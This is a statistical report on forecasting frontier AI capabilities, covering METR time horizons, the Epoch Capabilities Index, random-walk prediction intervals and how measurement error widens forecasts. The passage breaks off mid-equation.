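# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities when today's parameters are uncertain

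## What is uncertain in a forecast of AI capabilities

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, will be able to do. An AI system here means a trained language model or an agent, which is a language model with tools that works through a task in many steps. Most quantitative forecasts fit a trend to test results from existing systems, extend it to a later date and put a range around the answer. Setting the width of that range is the hard part, because the forecaster is uncertain about several things at once and can easily allow for one while forgetting the rest.

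In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, forecast the longest "50% time horizon" any AI system would have at the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains her reasoning. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile around 15 and an 80th percentile around 40.

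She did not know the current level, meaning the latent ability of the best AI systems on the day of the forecast, which nobody observes directly. The five hours were an estimate, and when METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks later that January, it put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If ability multiplies at a steady rate, a starting value that is too low by a factor of two makes the forecast too low by the same factor.

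The growth rate was uncertain too. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for systems since 2019, 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, five hours would grow in a year to about 18, 35 or 86 hours.

All three sums assume that the trend then continues at a constant rate for a year. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. Some later evidence suggests a faster pace instead. A METR investigation from November 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that capability scores for Anthropic's systems had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That result covers one company and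 uses the company's own version of an ability index.

Even a forecaster who had the level, the rate and the shape right would miss by some amount because of future noise, the scatter of new systems around any trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon of about 12 hours was more than double its predecessor's. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. It is hard to say how much of the jump was real, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

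The question itself is also ambiguous. It could refer to the latent ability of the best system in December or to the number METR publishes for that system, which has measurement error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. A forecast of the published number therefore depends partly on how METR will test the system.

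### What "parameter" means

The word "parameter" has three meanings in this field. Engineers use it for the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer knows the value of every weight but cannot tell from them how the system will behave, so developers have to test their own systems.

In the statistics of testing, a parameter is usually an AI system's latent ability, a single number inferred from its test results. In trend fitting, the parameters are the trend coefficients, which are the fixed unknowns in the forecasting formula, such as the growth rate or the exponent in a scaling law (a fitted formula relating training inputs, such as computation and data, to loss or performance). "Today's parameters" here means latent abilities and trend coefficients, not a network's weights.

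"Model" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a language model or a statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the word only for statistical models, and this report does the same below wherever a reader could confuse the two.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's task set from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. This gave no usable figure for 29% of tasks, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian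 report that this length is 4 minutes for GPT-4.

The curve is logistic. In the form that METR (2026) gave in a March note on its modelling assumptions, the probability that a system succeeds on a task of human length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers fitted separately for each AI system. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

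$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At an 80% success rate, the bracket equals one quarter. If a system's $h$ is 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 and about 70 minutes with a shallower slope of 0.6. The same system can therefore have a horizon of half a day or about an hour, depending on how much reliability the reader wants, so a forecast has to include the success rate.

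The 50% horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can run on its own. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average, and a system's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used. In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, the success curve is an average over a distribution of tasks, so a different distribution gives a different horizon for the same system.

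### How Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index that joins many benchmarks into one scale. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a score.) Single benchmarks are useful only for a while, because a very hard one gives every system a score near zero and an easy one gives every system a score near 100%. The paper behind the index, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supposes that the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

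$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped logistic function, $C_m$ is the ability of the system, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ says how sharply scores rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers together to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. Two systems that never took the same test still end up on one scale, as long as other systems link their tests.

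Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still held, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would correspond to about three doublings. The original fit used least squares, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced with a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

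Both measures belong to item response theory, the family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. METR bases difficulty on human working time, which gives its results a unit that people understand. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores, so it can include many more tests, but its index has no unit. A single number also hides uneven ability. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall but trails it, 164 to 167, on the software version of the index. A record score may also be a poor guide to performance in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI systems on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

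### Why forecasters use a logarithmic scale

Horizons have grown from GPT-4's 4 minutes to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 180 in three years. On an ordinary chart the early systems would all lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic chart equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 5 hours to 10 is as long as the step from 50 to 100. Each is one doubling. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, then after $T$ days

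$$\log_2 H(T) = \log_2 H(0) + \frac{T}{d}$$

which is a straight line with the current level as its starting height and $1/d$ as its slope. Steady doubling, or exponential growth, looks straight on such a chart. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 110 days multiplies it by 10. The straightness does not come from the way METR estimates horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates enter the estimates nowhere, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

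Errors in time-horizon estimates also tend to be multiplicative. METR says the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of 12 hours would have a range of 6 to 24 hours. That range is one doubling in each direction, although it extends further above 12 hours than below.

The logarithmic scale also separates the level from the growth rate. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found this pattern when reworking METR's human task times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

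Equal steps on the chart need not be equally hard, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What an interval is about

A confidence interval is a range for a parameter, calculated by a method that would capture the true value at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time, if the data were collected many times. METR gets its intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has, refits the curve each time and looks at how much the horizon changes. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best systems improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67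 for this trend coefficient.

A credible interval also concerns a parameter, but it comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution over the parameter and updates it on the data. A 95% credible interval contains the parameter with 95% probability, given the data and that starting distribution. A prediction interval concerns a future result. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours was a prediction interval with a stated probability of 60%.

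A trend line can be much more certain than a forecast of the next system. Suppose 25 AI systems come out during a period without growth, tests measure each of them perfectly, and the trend line is flat at an estimated 10 hours. Individual systems scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The 95% confidence interval for the line then runs from about 8.7 to 11.5 hours, while the 95% prediction interval for the next system runs from 5 to 20 hours. With 2,500 systems, the interval for the line shrinks to between 9.9 and 10.1 hours, but the interval for the next system hardly changes, because almost all of its width comes from the scatter. Someone who used the confidence interval for the line to forecast the next release would be wrong most of the time.

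More data about the present can reduce only part of the total uncertainty in a forecast. Measurement error in the current level is reducible. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Error in the past growth rate also shrinks as results accumulate. More data about the present cannot reduce future noise. Even with perfect knowledge of Opus 4.5, no one could have predicted how far from the trend its successor would land. Uncertainty about the shape of the trend is partly reducible, since data on past systems can count against some shapes, but those data may show no sign of a slowdown that has yet to begin.

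## How uncertainty about level and growth widens a forecast interval

The separate sources of error in a forecast combine by a simple rule about variance, the average squared distance between a quantity and its mean. Let $Y$ be a future result, for example the logarithm of the longest time horizon a year from now. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown in the forecasting model, such as the current level and the growth rate. The law of total variance states that

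$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first term is the variance from future noise that would remain if the forecaster knew $\theta$, averaged over the plausible values of $\theta$. The second term is the variance of the central forecast across those values.

The law follows from splitting the difference between $Y$ and its overall mean into two parts, $Y$ minus the central forecast for a given $\theta$ and that forecast minus the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives two squares and a cross term. For any fixed $\theta$, the first difference averages zero and the second is constant, so the cross term averages zero. The averages of the two squares are the two terms of the law.

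Suppose that growth over the next year will be either 2 or 4 doublings, with equal probability, and that future noise has a standard deviation of 1 doubling in either case. The noise contributes a variance of 1. The two possible growth values each lie 1 doubling from their mean of 3, so uncertainty about growth contributes another 1. The total variance is 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41. A plug-in forecast, which treats estimated parameters as if they were the true ones, would set growth at 3 and have a standard deviation of only 1. Its interval would be centred correctly but would be about 30% too narrow.

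Plug-in forecasts are common. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, call them normal practice when meteorologists correct the output of weather models. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, say that technology forecasters also seldom acknowledge parameter uncertainty.

### The random walk with drift

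A random walk with drift is about the simplest forecasting model in which both terms appear. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the horizon at step $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where the drift $\mu$ is the average growth per step and $n_t$ is an independent, normally distributed shock with standard deviation $K$. Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. This differs from a straight line with scatter around it, where an unusually good release has no bearing on the next one. In a random walk, a jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises the starting point for every later system.

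With $m$ past steps, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average step, $\hat\mu$, which has a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecast for $\tau$ steps ahead is the latest value plus $\tau\hat\mu$, and its error is

$$\tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The first part depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, so their variances add:

$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

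Future noise adds $K^2\tau$ to the variance, which grows in proportion to the number of steps because independent shocks partly cancel. An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast in the same direction at every step, so it adds $K^2\tau^2/m$, which grows with the square of the number of steps. The two contributions are equal when $\tau = m$, and uncertainty about growth is larger after that. With two years of data, this uncertainty contributes little to a forecast for the next quarter but makes up half the variance of a forecast two years ahead.

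The forecaster also has to estimate $K$, usually from the same few steps. When those steps happen to be unusually even, the estimate is too small and the forecast error is large relative to it. Errors divided by the estimated $K$ therefore take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution. They follow a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. At $m = 8$, a 95% interval has to extend 2.36 estimated standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, and at $m = 5$, 2.78.

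### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used yearly costs to test how well this formula describes real forecasting errors. They collected 66 series, for products as different as transistors, solar panels, milk and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each hindcast, they fitted the random walk to only the five latest yearly changes up to some past year, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year and forecast horizon up to 20 years gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by its technology's estimated $K$ to put all the errors on one scale, so that they could test the formula on slowly improving chemical processes and rapidly improving electronics together.

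The squared errors grew with distance roughly as $\tau + \tau^2/m$, but were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel less than they would if they were independent. They replaced the shock $n_t$ with $v_t + a\,v_{t-1}$, in which a fraction $a$ of each year's shock carries over into the next, and used one value of $a$ for all technologies. With $a = 0.63$, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones from three to twenty years ahead. At one and two years, the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but chance could explain the difference. The pooled errors also followed the Student t distribution.

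Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it produced this match, so the overall size of the errors is weak evidence for the method. Averaging the values estimated from the individual series gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The match across twenty forecast distances is better evidence, because adjusting a single number cannot guarantee it. However, their selection of technologies probably makes the result look better than it should. They judged improvement on each complete series, including the years being hindcast, and so left out technologies whose progress had petered out. Even in the selected group, progress tended to be slower than forecast at distances of more than eleven years.

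From 33 yearly changes in solar panel costs, they estimated that costs fall by about 10% a year, with a $K$ of 0.15 in natural logarithms. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. With the same figures, a plug-in forecast with independent shocks gives 0.3%. Adding uncertainty about growth raises this to 1.3%, and including the autocorrelation raises it to about 5%.

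A variant of the method replaces time with experience, measured by cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues applied it to the costs of 51 products and found that the error variance again has a part from future noise and a part from estimation. The estimation part grows with the square of future growth in production. If production had grown steadily and then began to grow twice as fast, this part would quadruple, because the forecaster would be extrapolating twice as far. The same group has since extended its forecasts to technologies that follow S-curves. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the world's solar output in 2050, a factor of 16.

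### What differs for AI

Most of the technology series record costs or prices, but a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement, as Nguyen and Fithian stress when they compare METR's chart with Moore's law. The formula above treats the latest value as exact, so it has no term for error in the current level.

Estimates of level and growth also depend on how capabilities are measured. When METR moved to its enlarged task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises the number of doublings in a year from 2.2 to 2.8. This shift came from changes to the tests and to the set of systems METR measured again, not from any new AI system. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns against assuming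 that a narrow confidence band covers this kind of uncertainty.

METR explains that its published interval for the doubling time since 2023 represents how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The interval leaves out the chance scatter of the releases, which is the source of the $K^2/m$ term in the random walk.

Releases are also unevenly spaced. METR adds systems when it has the capacity, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent systems without a measured horizon. A forecaster who wants quarterly data can use the longest horizon recorded by the end of each quarter. Because that record can never fall, its shocks cannot be exactly normally distributed.

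Finally, Farmer and Lafond considered their individual series too short to estimate autocorrelation reliably, so they pooled 53 of them. AI forecasters can't do the same, because there is only one frontier. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest, halved about 1.2 times a year on average, with yearly shocks nearly as large as the average fall. Time horizons have doubled more than twice a year since 2023. If the pattern carries over from costs to horizons, which is far from certain, the noise in future AI progress may be large.

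### A worked example one year ahead

Suppose a forecaster has two years of quarterly data and wants to predict the time horizon a year ahead, so that $m = 8$ and $\tau = 4$. Let the shocks have a standard deviation of $K = 0.4$ doublings a quarter. Future noise has a variance of $0.16 \times 4 = 0.64$, or a standard deviation of 0.80 doublings. Uncertainty about the growth rate adds $0.16 \times 16/8 = 0.32$ to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 0.98 doublings.

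Now let the latest measurement have an error with a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, about what the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. The error enters the forecast twice. It shifts the starting point, and it also shifts the growth rate, because the average of the steps depends only on the first and last points:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

If the latest value is too high by $e$, the estimated growth is too high by $e/m$ per step, and the forecast is too high by

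$$e + \tau\,\frac{e}{m} = e\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{m}\right) = 1.5\,e$$

The measurement error therefore contributes $(1.5 \times 0.93)^2 \approx 1.95$ to the variance, twice as much as future noise and growth-rate uncertainty together. The total standard deviation is about 1.70 doublings. The table converts these figures to hours for a median forecast of 24 hours and shows the chance that the horizon exceeds 96 hours, two doublings above the median.

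| Sources of error included | Standard deviation (doublings) | 90% prediction interval | Chance of exceeding 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future noise | 0.80 | 10 to 60 hours | 0.6% |
| Future noise and growth rate | 0.98 | 8 to 73 hours | 2% |
| Future noise, growth rate and latest measurement | 1.70 | 3 to 168 hours | 12% |

The median is the same in every row, but the chance of passing the threshold rises twentyfold. People planning for a dangerous or profitable capability usually care about a threshold like this, and a plug-in forecast can badly misjudge the chance of passing it even when its median looks reasonable.

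The example assumes normal errors, a known $K$ and an exact first point. If 0.4 were instead estimated from the eight steps, using the Student t distribution would raise the 2% in the second row to 4%. If the first point had an error of 0.93, independent of the last point's error, it would be multiplied by only $\tau/m = 0.5$ and would raise the total from 1.70 to 1.77. A mistake in the human task times can give both points partly the same error. If their errors were identical, only the level would shift, and the total would fall to 1.35.

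Shocks that carry over from one step to the next would widen the interval. With the value of 0.63 from the cost data, the standard deviation in the second row would be 1.25 instead of 0.98. There is no good reason to expect exactly this value for quarterly AI data, but independence between shocks is also an assumption, and it makes the interval narrower.

Estimating $K$ from real data is also harder than the example suggests. If each quarterly measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.93, the observed steps would have a standard deviation of about 1.37, even though that of the true shocks was only 0.4. A forecaster who estimated $K$ from the observed steps would mistake measurement error for real, accumulating change in ability. State-space models are designed to separate measurement error from real change.

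### Corrections to a plug-in forecast

In simple cases there is an exact formula for the missing variance. When a forecaster fits a straight line to $n$ points with independent scatter, the correct predictive distribution (the distribution of the future result after allowing for unknown parameters) is a Student t with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. In the form that Siegert and colleagues give for weather forecasts, its squared scale is

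$$\hat c^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\right]$$

where $\hat c$ is the estimated scatter around the line, $x^*$ is the point to forecast and $\bar x$ is the mean of the past points. The 1 in the bracket stands for future noise, the $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. A plug-in forecast keeps only the 1.

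The correction is usually small for weather forecasts. Siegert and colleagues describe a typical case with 20 past forecasts and a new one that lies a standard deviation from their average, where the bracketed term is 1.1. The correction is larger for AI forecasters because they extrapolate beyond all their data. With nine quarterly points and a forecast four quarters past the last one, the bracketed term is 2.18. Together with the heavier tails, this makes the correct 95% interval about 1.8 times as wide as the plug-in interval.

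Where no formula exists, a forecaster can use the predictive bootstrap, which Siegert and colleagues credit to a 1989 proposal by Harris. The forecaster draws a new data set of the original size at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and refits the model. Each refit gives slightly different parameter values, and so a forecast distribution with its own centre and its own future noise. After many repetitions, the average of these distributions is the predictive distribution. The forecaster can get the same distribution by adding one random draw of future noise to the central forecast from each refit and pooling the results. Leaving out the noise, which is easy to do, gives a confidence interval for the trend instead of a prediction interval.

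Siegert and colleagues tested these corrections on forecasts of yearly temperature, of a seasonal pressure pattern over the North Atlantic, and of temperature two days ahead. In all three, allowing for parameter uncertainty made the forecasts more skilful and more reliable, mainly by improving the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

For a random walk, the forecaster must resample the steps rather than the levels, because shuffling the levels would destroy their order. Resampling is also less reliable with little data. With eight steps, it understates the variance of the average step by an eighth, and it cannot produce a kind of shock that those steps do not contain.

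Forecasters can also measure past forecast errors directly. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) sets the variance for each distance ahead from the errors of all earlier forecasts at that distance, much as the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve do for their published projections. These errors already include the effects of misjudged growth and autocorrelated shocks, so those effects don't need a formula. Residuals, the gaps between a fitted line and the data behind it, are a poor substitute. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on residuals were too narrow. Measuring past errors is difficult for AI because the record is short. METR's series starts in 2019, so it contains only about seven separate one-year periods. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compared approaches across several kinds of forecasting problem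 in *Beyond Point Forecasts* and found that no method was best for all of them.

### Whether more data would make the problem go away

Uncertainty about level and growth matters mainly in small samples. The error in an estimated parameter typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, as in the textbook example in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes, 2019), while future noise stays the same. With enough data, a plug-in forecast would be nearly right.

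The argument is correct, but frontier releases are scarce. METR counted 17 systems that were the best of their time in its original data and 11 in the enlarged version. Simplifications that are harmless in large samples can matter in samples this small. Beutner and colleagues point out that forecasters often act as if they had two independent series, one for estimating the parameters and another for the starting point, when they are using the same data for both. In the worked example, treating the errors in the starting point and growth rate as independent would give a total of 1.43 doublings instead of 1.70.

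In a random walk, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last points, so its precision depends on how many years the data cover, and extra releases between those points add nothing. In the worked example, two years of data leave a standard deviation of 0.57 doublings a year in the growth rate. Halving that would take eight years of data, which is longer than METR's series. If releases scatter independently around a fixed line, however, extra points within the same period make the estimated slope more precise. A dozen points can hardly settle which description is right, and Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series much too short for the standard tests.

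Using older data can also make a forecast worse if the growth rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the history from 4 to 16 yearly steps, which suggests that growth rates in their technologies were fairly stable. METR's doubling times get shorter the later the starting year, so there is less reason to be confident that the oldest data describe current growth.

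A long history also does not improve the measurement of the newest system. In the worked example, an unlimited number of past steps would remove the uncertainty about growth and reduce the weight on the latest measurement error from 1.5 to 1. The standard deviation would still be 1.23 doublings, and the chance of exceeding 96 hours would be 5%, compared with 0.6% in the plug-in forecast.

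## How precisely the ability of current AI systems is known

In the worked example, the error in the latest measurement, 0.93 doublings, was the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. That figure comes from METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How METR makes an interval

METR resamples separately for each AI system. Its tasks belong to 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. METR draws 79 families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It repeats this process many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

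Each redraw leaves out 37% of the families on average, so the interval mostly shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR has. Redrawing only the attempts would give a much narrower and misleading interval. Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so they add much less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%.

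The interval for Opus 4.6 spans $\log_2(66/5.3) = 3.64$ doublings. A 95% interval from a normal distribution spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.93 doublings. The table applies the same calculation to other systems. METR published the first four intervals in January 2026, before a March correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Distance to lower and upper limit (doublings) | Standard error (doublings) |
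|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.54 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 and 2.5 | 0.93 |

Estimates are most precise for o3, an OpenAI system from 2025, and become less precise as horizons lengthen. The upper side of the interval grows faster than the lower side, and for Opus 4.6 it is twice as long. A forecaster who centres a symmetric error of 0.93 on 12 hours gets a range of 3.4 to 42 hours, which is too low at both ends. The upper side is long because the estimate jumps upwards in some redraws. This does not make the true horizon likely to be above 12 hours, and most of the corrections that METR has tried would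 lower the estimate.

METR's successive estimates of o3's horizon also give some idea of the error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025), which introduced the method, put it at around 110 minutes. METR later listed 94 minutes, then got 78 with the same tasks on new testing software and 121 with the enlarged task set. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in asking whether a new system was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

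### Saturation

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the system usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. A system that passed every task would have no finite horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, as Lee explains, so METR had little evidence to bound its ability from above. No task takes a person more than 30 hours. The upper limit of 66 hours comes from redraws that contain few of the tasks Opus 4.6 failed, where the fitted curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest task.

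The slope of the success curve shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. At the horizon, the logistic curve from the first section falls by

$$\frac{\beta \ln 2}{4}$$

for each doubling of task length. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, which implies a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6, so its chance of success falls by only about 10 percentage points per doubling. If the measured success rate on tasks near the horizon is wrong by 10 points, the horizon is wrong by about one doubling. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and 10% of 31 is about three tasks.

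Alexander Barry found a real case of this in his March 2026 note for METR. About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI company could have trained on them. When Barry recalculated the 50% horizons without these tasks, most systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, a small group of AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign of memorisation. The successes were probably genuine, and Barry took the drop as a sign of how noisy the measurement is.

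The same weakness makes the test easy to game. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best systems of 2025 had reached, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its systems' measured horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that this casts more doubt on the estimates for individual systems than on the conclusion that horizons grow exponentially, which is based on six years of results and similar trends in other data sets.

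Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise, but in early 2026 the gain was short-lived. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the standard error for Opus 4.5 fell from 0.90 doublings to 0.54. Less than a month later, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, with a standard error as large as the one for Opus 4.5 before the change. Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

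High success rates are even harder to measure. Kwa calculated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### The choice of curve

METR's intervals assume that the logistic curve is the right shape and that the software fits it correctly. Until 3 March 2026, the software made every curve slightly too shallow because its penalty on steep slopes, a common way to prevent extreme fits, was too strong. Barry explains that this raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, which would have exaggerated both growth and the current level.

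Easy tasks cause a more persistent problem. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. A steep logistic curve gives a strong system almost no chance of failing such tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. With no very long tasks to constrain it, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing the results of Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

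Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves with thicker tails, and some followed the data without any fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted a system's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system gave the best predictions.

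Nguyen and Fithian took that common-slope curve as their baseline and relaxed its remaining assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. With data on 26 AI systems, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

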